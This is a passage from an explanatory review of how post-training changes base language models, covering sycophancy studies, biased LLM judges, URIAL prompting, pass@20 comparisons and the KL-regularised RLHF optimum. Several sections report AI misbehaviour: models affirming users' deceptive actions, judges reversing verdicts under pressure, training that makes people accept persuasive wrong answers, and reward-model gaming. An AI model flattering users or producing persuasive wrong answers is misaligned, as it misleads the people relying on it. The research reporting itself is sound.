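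People also seem to like flattery even when it doesn't help them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The same answers made them less inclined to act prosocially, so the answers they preferred were probably the less useful ones. The experiments didn't include base models, so they don't show how much of the flattery came from post-training.

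OpenAI's contractors may have been less prone than users to prefer flattering answers, because they ranked answers to other people's prompts. An answer that praised a customer's business plan wasn't praising the contractor. Arena voters and ChatGPT users judge answers to their own questions, so they know better what they meant to ask, but they also enjoy the compliments.

### Language models as judges

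Many tests now use a language model instead of human judges, because it is cheaper and can compare thousands of answers in an afternoon. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a judge can fail. It makes an error when it fails to identify the better answer, for example by accepting that the square root of 36 is 7. It shows a bias when something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict. In one of the paper's examples of bias, the correct answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one states the opposite but cites volume 4 of an invented reference work.

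Zhou and colleagues measured bias using only pairs that a judge had first got right, so that they wouldn't count other errors as bias. They then added an irrelevant feature and checked whether the judge still got the pairs right. They tried 12 such features, including length, attractive formatting, confidence and flattery, on 18 judges. The judges showed substantial biases, but which ones varied a lot between judges.

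Model judges can also change their verdicts under pressure. Wu had 15 of them choose between answers and then pushed them to reverse their choices. Among the 13 with clean data, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Most evaluations use a single, unchallenged verdict, so this matters more for judges that discuss their decisions with other models or users.

A model judge can predict people's votes very well. Across the ten agent-trained models in *RSI Arena*, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.95 with scores on WildBench, a set of chat tasks graded by a model, but only 0.10 with scores on a mathematics competition with checkable answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. These findings can both be true if model judges favor the same things in an answer as people do, which may include length.

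## Which version of the base model is the fair comparison

Because a base model's answers depend so much on how someone uses it, a comparison has to fix which version of it the assistant faces. Researchers have used at least four:

- the bare model, which gets the request and nothing else
- the prompted model, which also gets instructions or worked examples
- the sampled model, which answers the same request many times and gets credit if any attempt succeeds
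- the lightly tuned model, which has had a short round of supervised training

OpenAI's researchers compared InstructGPT with three of these at the largest size, and its lead varied a good deal:

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, bare | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 answers | 73 ± 2% |

The 71% and 73% figures are within each other's margin of error, although labelers preferred the supervised model to prompted GPT-3 in direct comparisons.

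### An hour of prompt writing

The prefix used for the 71% result came from a small contest. Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prefixes. Ouyang and colleagues chose one of Almeida's because it earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a validation set of prompts.

Two hours of work and four candidate prefixes are very little compared with the tens of thousands of prompts used to train InstructGPT. A longer search would probably have lowered the 71% further, though nobody knows by how much. Human feedback also influenced the choice of prefix, since the reward model used to select it was trained on the labelers' rankings.

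### How few token choices differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at what a prompt would have to change. They had an assistant, Llama 2 7B Chat, answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave its base model the request and the assistant's answer so far, and recorded how high the base model ranked the assistant's next token.

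The base model ranked the token the assistant chose first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5% to 7% of the assistant's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". In one answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen the key word "Chihuahua" and the details of the breed's weight and length. The two models also differed less as the answer went on.

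Lin and colleagues see this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mainly teaches form. But the base model was continuing the assistant's text at every position, so it never had to recover from a bad start. If the two models agreed on each token independently 77.7% of the time, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row only 0.6% of the time. This figure is rough because real disagreements aren't independent, but one different word near the beginning can lead to a very different answer.

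Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. In an answer about who created Superman, the assistant gave the word "artists" a probability of 48% and the base model gave it 13%. The word was still the base model's third choice, so the position doesn't count as shifted.

A small share of tokens can also have a large effect on accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that uses no human preferences. With the more conservative of two training recipes, the models' predictions were almost identical at over 98% of positions. The base model then attempted problems from the 2024 AIME, with the trained model choosing the token wherever the two clearly disagreed. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Conversely, inserting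 about 29 of the base model's tokens was enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to 8%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports a concentrated effect on mathematical text, where the 5% of tokens the model was least certain about accounted for half of the total change from reinforcement learning. So the training in Lin's experiment could have had a large effect even though it shifted a low percentage of tokens. That low percentage does suggest that a prompt might achieve much of the same effect, if it can steer the model at those tokens.

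### Three examples instead of training

Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt that contains a short list of rules and three questions with example answers. The questions are how to torture a friend who stole money, how to get a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. Each answer opens with a greeting and ends on a friendly note. Two contain numbered lists, and the one about torture is a polite refusal. The same prompt precedes every request, so a computer can process it once and reuse the result.

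GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated safety on 200 malicious ones. The averages over all six scores were:

| Model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Official assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

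The style of the examples mattered more than their topic. Llama 2 7B scored 4.33 with three carefully styled examples that were unrelated to the new request. It scored 3.72 when the researchers instead used the most similar of 800,000 stored requests as examples, and 3.18 with plainly written examples.

Human annotators mostly saw no difference between the prompted base models and the assistants. On 100 requests, they preferred Mistral with URIAL 20.0% of the time and the Mistral assistant 8.9% of the time, and called the other 71.1% ties. Counting ties as half a win, the prompted base model's win rate was about 56% for Mistral and 54% for Llama 2 70B.

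These results seriously challenge the idea that a base model needs extensive training before it can act as an assistant. But Lin and colleagues modeled their examples on the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the prompt includes some of what those models had already learned from human feedback. They also say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

### Newer assistants and follow-up questions

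URIAL did less well in a later test on more models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. They compared nine base models with their official assistants, including the base version of GPT-4, to which OpenAI had given them access. Five of the nine show the pattern:

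| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, assistant | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the assistant on the first answer for only two of the nine models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, and Lin and colleagues had used both in their experiment. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the prompted base model's first answers hardly improved, while the assistant's score rose by 1.6 points. URIAL had matched some fairly weak assistants, and post-training later improved.

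The second answers are poor partly because each example in the prompt contains only one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The best version of the prompt scored 6.71, still a point below the assistant.

They also searched for examples that improved results on MT-Bench. Adding three of these raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B's first answers from 6.95 to 7.81, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. But on a separate test, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%. Adding randomly chosen high-quality examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

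A bare base model's score also depends on how its output is sampled. When Mistral 7B v0.2 always chose its most probable token, with a penalty on repetition, it scored 6.61 on first answers without examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling hurt the bare model but had little effect on the assistant. Some of the advantage of post-training is therefore reliability under sampling settings that make a base model perform poorly. A study that reports a bare base model's score without its sampling settings omits important information.

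Prompting doesn't always close the gap on classification either, although fifteen examples did so for GPT-3 on sentiment. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and its assistant identical prompts for Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The base model was near chance with few examples and improved somewhat with many, but the assistant stayed well ahead. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, assistants from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all beat their base models with 32 examples in the prompt. Choosing among many unfamiliar categories probably takes more than seeing the answer format.

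*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) provides similar evidence. It adds to a base model only what it calls superficial knowledge, roughly the part of alignment that restyles the text. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but a gap remained on mathematics problems and TruthfulQA.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improves a base model's results by adding a second model, without changing the base model's parameters. The method intervenes only where the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain. There, the second model, called a value model, estimates how good the answer will turn out to be with each of the most likely tokens. The method then multiplies each token's probability by e^(βV), where V is the estimate and β sets the strength of the intervention.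 With Qwen3 base models, intervening on as few as 20% of tokens matched or beat the official assistants in several settings.

This method adds much more to the base model than a prompt of three examples does. The value model is as large as the base model and was trained on a reward model's scores, so feedback still shapes the answers, but it does so while the base model is answering instead of during its training. In their main tests, Hu and colleagues also graded the answers with a reward model from the same series as the one used to train the value model. They chose a different version to reduce the risk of gaming the score, but the two versions may well give high scores to the same kinds of answers.

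### A few thousand training examples

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with light tuning on the same data, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two were about equally good on first answers up to 50 examples, after which only tuning kept improving. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better at 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt.

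The tuned models consistently answered follow-up questions better than the prompted models did. Their follow-up answers improved as the number of training examples grew, even though every example was a single exchange, and tuned Mistral nearly reached the official assistant's score. The prompted models got worse, sometimes scoring below the bare model, apparently because they copied the examples too closely.

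Light tuning is therefore a much stronger baseline than a bare prompt, and on short conversations the full post-training process does only slightly better. Data quality mattered a lot. Both methods did clearly worse with an older instruction dataset than with SkillMix. SkillMix's developers used a model like GPT-4 Turbo to list the skills that the examples should cover, so, as with URIAL, an existing assistant contributed to the base model's results.

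### Twenty attempts at each problem

The most striking results in favor of base models come from Munjal and colleagues, who in January 2026 compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with the assistants trained from them. They measured pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 answers is correct, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), Math-500 (harder mathematics), and MedCalc (clinical calculations).

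| Test | Pairs in which the base model won | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 7 of 8 | 90.8% | 58.2% |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 4 of 8 | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| MedCalc, no examples | 6 of 8 | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| MedCalc, one example | 7 of 8 | 61.6% | 42.5% |
| Math-500 | 2 of 8 | 52.6% | 59.8% |

Taken at face value, instruction tuning often makes models worse at calculation. There are several reasons not to take it at face value.

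The base models and the assistants generated their 20 attempts differently. For a base model, the program started one answer with each of the 20 most probable first tokens, then kept adding the most probable next token, which guarantees 20 different openings. The assistants instead sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature T makes each token's chance proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability, so at 0.05 the exponent is 20. If one token has a probability of 60% and another 40%, the odds between them rise from 1.5:1 to about 3,300:1. The assistant's 20 attempts would therefore mostly have been copies of one answer. Munjal and colleagues left identical sampling for later work.

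**The output formats differed too.** Assistants had to put their reasoning and answer into a JSON structure, while base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted their answers. Something seems to have gone badly wrong for the assistants on GSM8K when the prompt contained no examples. The smallest assistant, Qwen3-0.6B, scored highest at 84.8%, while the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 67.6%. Kimi-K2 can evidently do grade-school arithmetic, since it scored 95.8% when the prompt contained examples.

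Some of the gaps depended on the grading program. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B led its assistant by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. For Qwen3-8B, a 12.4-point lead under one grader disappeared under the other. One grader treated two ways of typesetting the fraction 1/4 as different answers, and both graders rejected a bare "C" where the reference answer was "(C)".

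**Some of the published rows look like errors.** On MedCalc without examples, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama 3 3B, unrelated models from different developers, have identical scores to two decimal places in six of seven categories. Their scores of about 62% are also higher than the base Llama 3 70B's, and both fall by more than 15 points when the prompt includes an example. The two widest gaps on this test, 33 and 23 points, depend on these rows. In the one-example results, the row for the base Qwen3-0.6B repeats every figure from Qwen3-8B's row without examples, and the Qwen3-0.6B pair is the only one in which the assistant won.

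Other work finds large gains on the same kind of problem, though they vary between model families. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B scored 38% on GSM8K as a base model and 76% as an assistant. The January comparison probably still shows that large base models can solve most grade-school problems when given 20 varied attempts. It doesn't establish that their assistants would solve fewer with the same number of attempts.

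### Base models that have already seen instructions

All these comparisons assume that a base model has only learned to predict ordinary text. That was reasonable for GPT-3 in 2020, but it is often false now. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, counts even a late stage of training on a smaller, usually specialized dataset as part of pretraining. Under such a definition, a model can be trained on many questions and answers and still be called "base".

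The clearest measurement of the effect comes from the video platform Bilibili. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) finished pretraining the same partly trained model, with 1.9 billion parameters, in two ways. One branch trained only on natural text, and the other trained on data that included 7% instructions, with everything else the same.

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
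|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K, word problems | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 63.2 | 57.8 |

A small amount of instruction data more than doubled the score on word problems before any post-training. The only score that fell was on HellaSwag, the closest of these tests to plain text prediction. But the finished models that Bilibili released don't show that drop. The ordinary base model scored 80.7 on HellaSwag, while the "Pure" version, trained without instruction data, scored 62.6. Averaged over six tests, the ordinary model scored 64.9 and the "Pure" version 50.6. Only the ordinary model beats Llama 2 13B, a much larger model, on that average.

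Li, Zhang and colleagues note that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data. Olmo 3, whose developers added such data on purpose, is another documented case. Instruction-style text can also enter the pretraining data unnoticed. Milička and colleagues note that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on the output of other language models. They treat davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of such output.

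Mixing instructions into pretraining makes the measured gain from post-training smaller, because the model has already learned part of what post-training would teach. Developers can still use the comparison to see what the remaining training will add, but it can't show what a model learns from raw text alone unless they have also released something like the Pure version. Strong results from a recent base model with URIAL, or with 20 attempts, are ambiguous for the same reason, since they could come from raw text or from instructions mixed into pretraining.

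### Matching the baseline to the question

For an ordinary user, the fair comparison is with the bare base model, because people type a request, rarely add examples, and read one answer. The 85% preference rate is a reasonable estimate of how much InstructGPT's training helped someone using GPT-3 that way, although a bare base model from 2026 would probably lose by less.

A developer can write a prompt once and use it for millions of requests, so the base model prompted with examples chosen for the job is a better comparison. If the developer has a few thousand good answers and the hardware to train on them, the lightly tuned model is fairer still. Of OpenAI's two figures for GPT-3 without further training, the 71% (with examples in the prompt) is closer to a developer's situation than the 85% (without them).

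Crediting a model with the best of its 20 attempts is fair only if there is a way to identify the right one, such as a set of tests for a program. A doctor who gets 20 different dosages from a model, one of them correct, still doesn't know which one to prescribe.

Claims about ability need the strictest comparison. A base model that rambles after a bare request may still be able to do the task, so researchers have to give it good examples. They also have to give both models the same number of attempts, use the same sampling settings, and accept a correct answer in any form. Finally, they need to know what was in the pretraining data. None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions, and even one that did would leave open how to interpret success on the twentieth attempt.

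## Why training from human feedback changes the answers

A good prompt or training on a few thousand written answers can close much of the gap between a base model and an assistant, so people's rankings can't be the only cause of the assistant's lead. Between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI changed at least four things more or less together: the goal of the training, the written answers, the rankings and the range of prompts. Later experiments have isolated the effects of some of these changes, mostly in other models.

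### Predicting a page and answering a person

A base model treats a prompt as the beginning of a document and predicts how such documents continue. Suppose 10% of the web pages that open with a particular question continue with a good answer, while the rest continue with more questions, advertisements or a bad answer. A perfect predictor would then give the good answer 10% of the time. Adding parameters would bring a model closer to that 10%, not above it. This fits the finding that human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

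If this is the cause, a prompt that looks like a different kind of document should help, and it does. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) asked how InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions. A commenter called Jozdien replied that GPT-3 already had this ability. Given a question between "Q:" and "A:", GPT-3 answered it, though after a few lines it began to repeat itself and invent new questions.

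The difference in goals explains why GPT-3 did badly, but not why one remedy works better than another, since a prefix, demonstrations and rankings all make the model more likely to answer. Predicting web text doesn't seem to do much harm in itself. InstructGPT was still trained on it during reinforcement learning, and labelers liked its answers about as much as those of the version trained without it.

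### Learning to treat a prompt as a request

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but its data consists of requests followed by answers, and the text stops when the answer is complete. A model can lower its loss on this data by treating the text it is given as a request to carry out.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* includes a comparison that helps to show what demonstrations contribute. It tests Llama 2 as a base model, with the URIAL prompt, after fine-tuning on a small set of selected demonstrations called LIMA, and as Meta's official assistant:

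| Llama 2 | Base model | URIAL prompt | LIMA demonstrations | Official assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, word problems solved | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 23.0% |
| 13B, word problems solved | 6.6% | 17.7% | 11.4% | 32.4% |
| 7B, true and informative answers | 34% | 41% | 42% | 68% |
| 13B, true and informative answers | 23% | 50% | 51% | 71% |
| 7B, harmfulness (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.29 | 4.63 | 1.00 |
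| 13B, harmfulness (lower is better) | 4.34 | 1.23 | 4.61 | 1.00 |

The harmfulness scores are the best evidence here for this cause. The demonstrations made both models' responses to harmful requests more harmful. A base model may drift off topic after such a request, but a model that has learned to carry out requests carries out this one too. URIAL made responses less harmful, probably because one of its three examples is a refusal.

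The demonstrations did no better than the prompt on truthfulness, and both did much worse than the official assistant. That gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because Meta also used far more demonstrations of its own.

Demonstrations also teach style and some content, so a better score after supervised fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has learned to recognize requests. To test this more directly, rpglover64 proposed saving copies of the model during fine-tuning, giving each copy a hundred or more unfamiliar instructions, and counting how often it answers rather than continues the text. If the habit of answering appears early, before the answers improve, it is probably separate from the improvement in quality.

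### Judging an answer is easier than writing one

Someone who couldn't write a good advertisement can often tell which of two is better, so their rankings can contain information that their demonstrations would lack. *Position*, a 2026 paper on training models to be self-consistent, similarly assumes that, for models that learn from their own judgments, good outputs are easier to verify than to generate.

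Rankings also cover answers that the model wrote. A demonstration raises the probability of one good answer but doesn't target the bad answers the model tends to give. In reinforcement learning, a low score makes the model less likely to repeat a bad answer it has produced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a difference in the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training penalizes a model for missing any kind of answer in the data, whereas reinforcement learning penalizes it for its own low-scoring answers. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore leave out some good kinds of answer.

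The best evidence that the rankings add something comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-16, changes no parameters, so any improvement over a single answer must come from the reward model's information. GPT-4, as judge, preferred best-of-16 to the SFT model on both summaries of Reddit posts and general instructions.

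Full RLHF also beat the SFT model on both tasks. It did worse than best-of-16 on summaries but better on instructions. Kirk and colleagues didn't look into why. At least on summaries, choosing among answers the SFT model could already write was enough to account for the whole gain.

Best-of-n selection, which keeps whichever of n answers a reward model scores highest, changes a model's output distribution surprisingly little. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for 16 answers. They also proved that, by the reward model's scores, best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons with the original, or 94% for n = 16. A human judge would prefer best-of-n less often, since the reward model makes mistakes.

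Judging an answer isn't always easier than writing one. A judge may have to solve a mathematics problem to tell which of two solutions is right, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments, training models on human approval made people accept more wrong answers. The comparison between InstructGPT's training stages also isolates the effect of the training method less well than Kirk's does, because the stages used different prompts.

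### Habits that carry over to new tasks

If every training prompt has the same wording, a model can learn to respond to the wording. Prompts that ask for stories, summaries, lists and translations in many different phrasings have little in common except that a good answer does what the prompt asks. A model that learns this should also do better on requests unlike any in its training data.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested part of this idea on decision-making tasks. Supervised models were thought to memorize, and the paper attributes much of this to prompts that never varied. Models trained on varied instructions kept working when an instruction changed its meaning. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers helped them with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, these tasks have correct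 actions, so the result may not apply to essays or advice.

For ordinary language tasks, Ouyang and colleagues cite several earlier projects that consistently found that fine-tuning on a range of tasks with instructions improves performance on tasks outside the training set. InstructGPT's French story and its answer about code look like the same effect. But the effect doesn't extend to every kind of prompt. InstructGPT tended to accept false premises, such as the idea that eating socks has benefits, and the researchers suspect this was because few training prompts contained false premises.

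OpenAI's study didn't vary the range of prompts while keeping the rest of the training the same. The comparison with FLAN and T0 comes closest, but those models differed from InstructGPT in other ways too.

### The best possible result of reinforcement learning

The causes described so far are hypotheses about what a model learns. For the reinforcement learning step, we can also calculate what perfect training would produce, because the goal, reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines.

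Fix one prompt x and write π(y) for the probability of answer y. The aim is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the probabilities have to add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials, and restoring the prompt to the notation,

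π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers. In words, the optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales so that the total is 1.

Here is the calculation for a prompt with only three possible answers and β = 1:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × e^reward | New probability |
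|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Before training, the model already gave the best answer one time in twenty. After training, it gives that answer more often than either of the other two. A user who reads one answer would notice a large improvement.

The penalty stops the model from always giving answer C. Before training, the average reward is 0.40 and the penalty is zero, so the objective is 0.40. At the optimum, the objective is 0.87. Always giving C would raise the reward to 3, but the penalty would be ln 20, or 2.996, leaving an objective of about 0.004, which is worse than not training. Without the penalty, always giving C would be the best solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse onto the top answer would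 happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

OpenAI's penalty was much weaker than the one in the example. With β at 0.02, the factor is e^(50r), so C would get practically all the probability. InstructGPT didn't always give the same answer to a prompt, probably because its training stopped far short of this optimum.

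An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies the old probability. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but the practical limit is similar. Training uses answers that the model writes itself, so it will almost never reinforce an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance. A demonstration can raise the probability of such an answer directly, because a person supplies the text.

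This makes the choice of π_ref important. InstructGPT's reference was the SFT model, so the formula reweights the answers of a model that had already learned from demonstrations. When OpenAI tested whether a stronger penalty would prevent losses on public datasets, it also tried GPT-3 as the reference in the penalty and got similar results. But training still started from the SFT model, so the first answers available for reinforcement came from that model.

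Too much supervised training can leave a model's answers with little variety for reinforcement learning to select from. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately trained model with an overtrained one. The overtrained model solved slightly more mathematics problems on a single attempt (15.8% against 15.2%), but the average entropy of its next-token predictions had fallen from 0.184 to 0.024, so it nearly always produced the same words. Extra attempts raised its score by 11.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the moderately trained model. OpenAI may have avoided some of this by starting reinforcement learning from a model trained for only two passes over the demonstrations.

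Real training only approximates the formula. According to an identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the gap between a model's objective value and the best possible value equals β times the model's KL divergence from π*. In the example, this gap is 0.47 before training, and training is meant to reduce it. PPO uses a limited number of sampled answers and adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so improving the answers to one prompt can make the answers to another worse. InstructGPT's objective also includes a term for predicting pretraining text, and the formula strictly describes only the version without that term.

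Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach it. The persuasive but wrong answers that Wen describes are mostly a case of the wrong target, since the reward favored them, and better optimization would have made the problem worse.

### How much each stage contributed

OpenAI's win rates allow a rough estimate of how much each training step contributed. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 and 73% against the supervised fine-tuned model, which correspond to log-odds of 1.73 and 1.02. On that scale, supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two-fifths of the gain over GPT-3 and the later training for about three-fifths.

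Those fractions are rough, because win rates averaged over a mixture of tasks can't simply be added across stages. The stages also overlap. A model that already responds to prompts as requests produces better answers for the reward model to score, so demonstrations might contribute more to the final result than the gain from their own step suggests.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All of this concerns prompts similar to those in training. Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the gain from reinforcement learning holds when the inputs differ from the training data. Their summarization models were trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested on summarizing news articles. They tested instruction models from an earlier project called AlpacaFarm on two new sets of prompts. One was AlpacaEval, a mixture from public datasets, and the other consisted of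 requests with several steps that build on each other.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers. RLHF had a higher win rate than supervised fine-tuning on every set, familiar or new. This alone doesn't show that RLHF generalizes better, because a model that starts ahead can lose just as much on new inputs and still be ahead. Kirk and colleagues also calculated the generalization gap, the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on new ones. If one hypothetical model falls from 70% to 60% and another from 60% to 50%, both have a gap of 10 points.

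The RLHF and SFT models had similar gaps on news summaries and AlpacaEval, and RLHF had a clear advantage only on the multi-step requests, the hardest of the three changes. But the answer depends partly on the measure, because in direct comparisons RLHF's win rate against the SFT model rose by about 3.5 points from familiar prompts to AlpacaEval.

Recognizing a good summary may carry over to new kinds of text more easily than writing one. The reward model predicted human choices with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. People also agree with each other less on news, so the reward model had lost little or none of its ability to judge summaries. Best-of-16 declined by as much as the SFT model did, which suggests that the reward model chose among the summaries as well as before, even though the summaries themselves were worse.

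These were small models by current standards, and a model judged their answers. The SFT answers in AlpacaFarm came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rather than from people. The experiment compared stages of post-training with each other and did not include a base model.

Later work casts doubt on whether reinforcement learning has a special advantage here. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. The reward was for correct answers and did not involve human preferences. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse.

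But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When Hou and colleagues used the same number of correct solutions for supervised training, about 39,000, it performed almost as well. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total, it performed equally well, perhaps because failed solutions still contain useful steps. The best mixture outperformed reinforcement learning, but nine-tenths of its solutions came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so it still depended on that training.

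Some of the difference may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, an exam whose questions mostly have ten options, one of the supervised models scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse most of the model's answers.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the difference between performance on training prompts and on new ones. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much data would halve it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, and it doesn't compare RLHF with supervised training.

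### Whether the feedback has to be human

OpenAI's InstructGPT study shows that training with human feedback worked. It can't show that the feedback worked because it came from humans, since the study had no version of the model trained on the same prompts with feedback from another source.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the missing comparison on three narrower tasks, with Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained one reward model on people's choices and another on the choices of a large language model, then used each to train the same small model. The AI labeler saw every pair of answers twice, in both orders, because models tend to favor one position. People judged the results:

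| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Feedback from an AI of the same size as the trained model, against SFT | 68% | not tested |
| Scores directly from a small AI, without a reward model, against SFT | 74% | 66% |

Human and AI feedback worked practically equally well on the first two tasks. On the third, avoiding harm, people rated 64% of the SFT model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human feedback and 88% after training on AI feedback. Models trained on either source wrote longer answers than the SFT model, but still beat it after a correction for length. Combining the two sources did not improve on human feedback alone.

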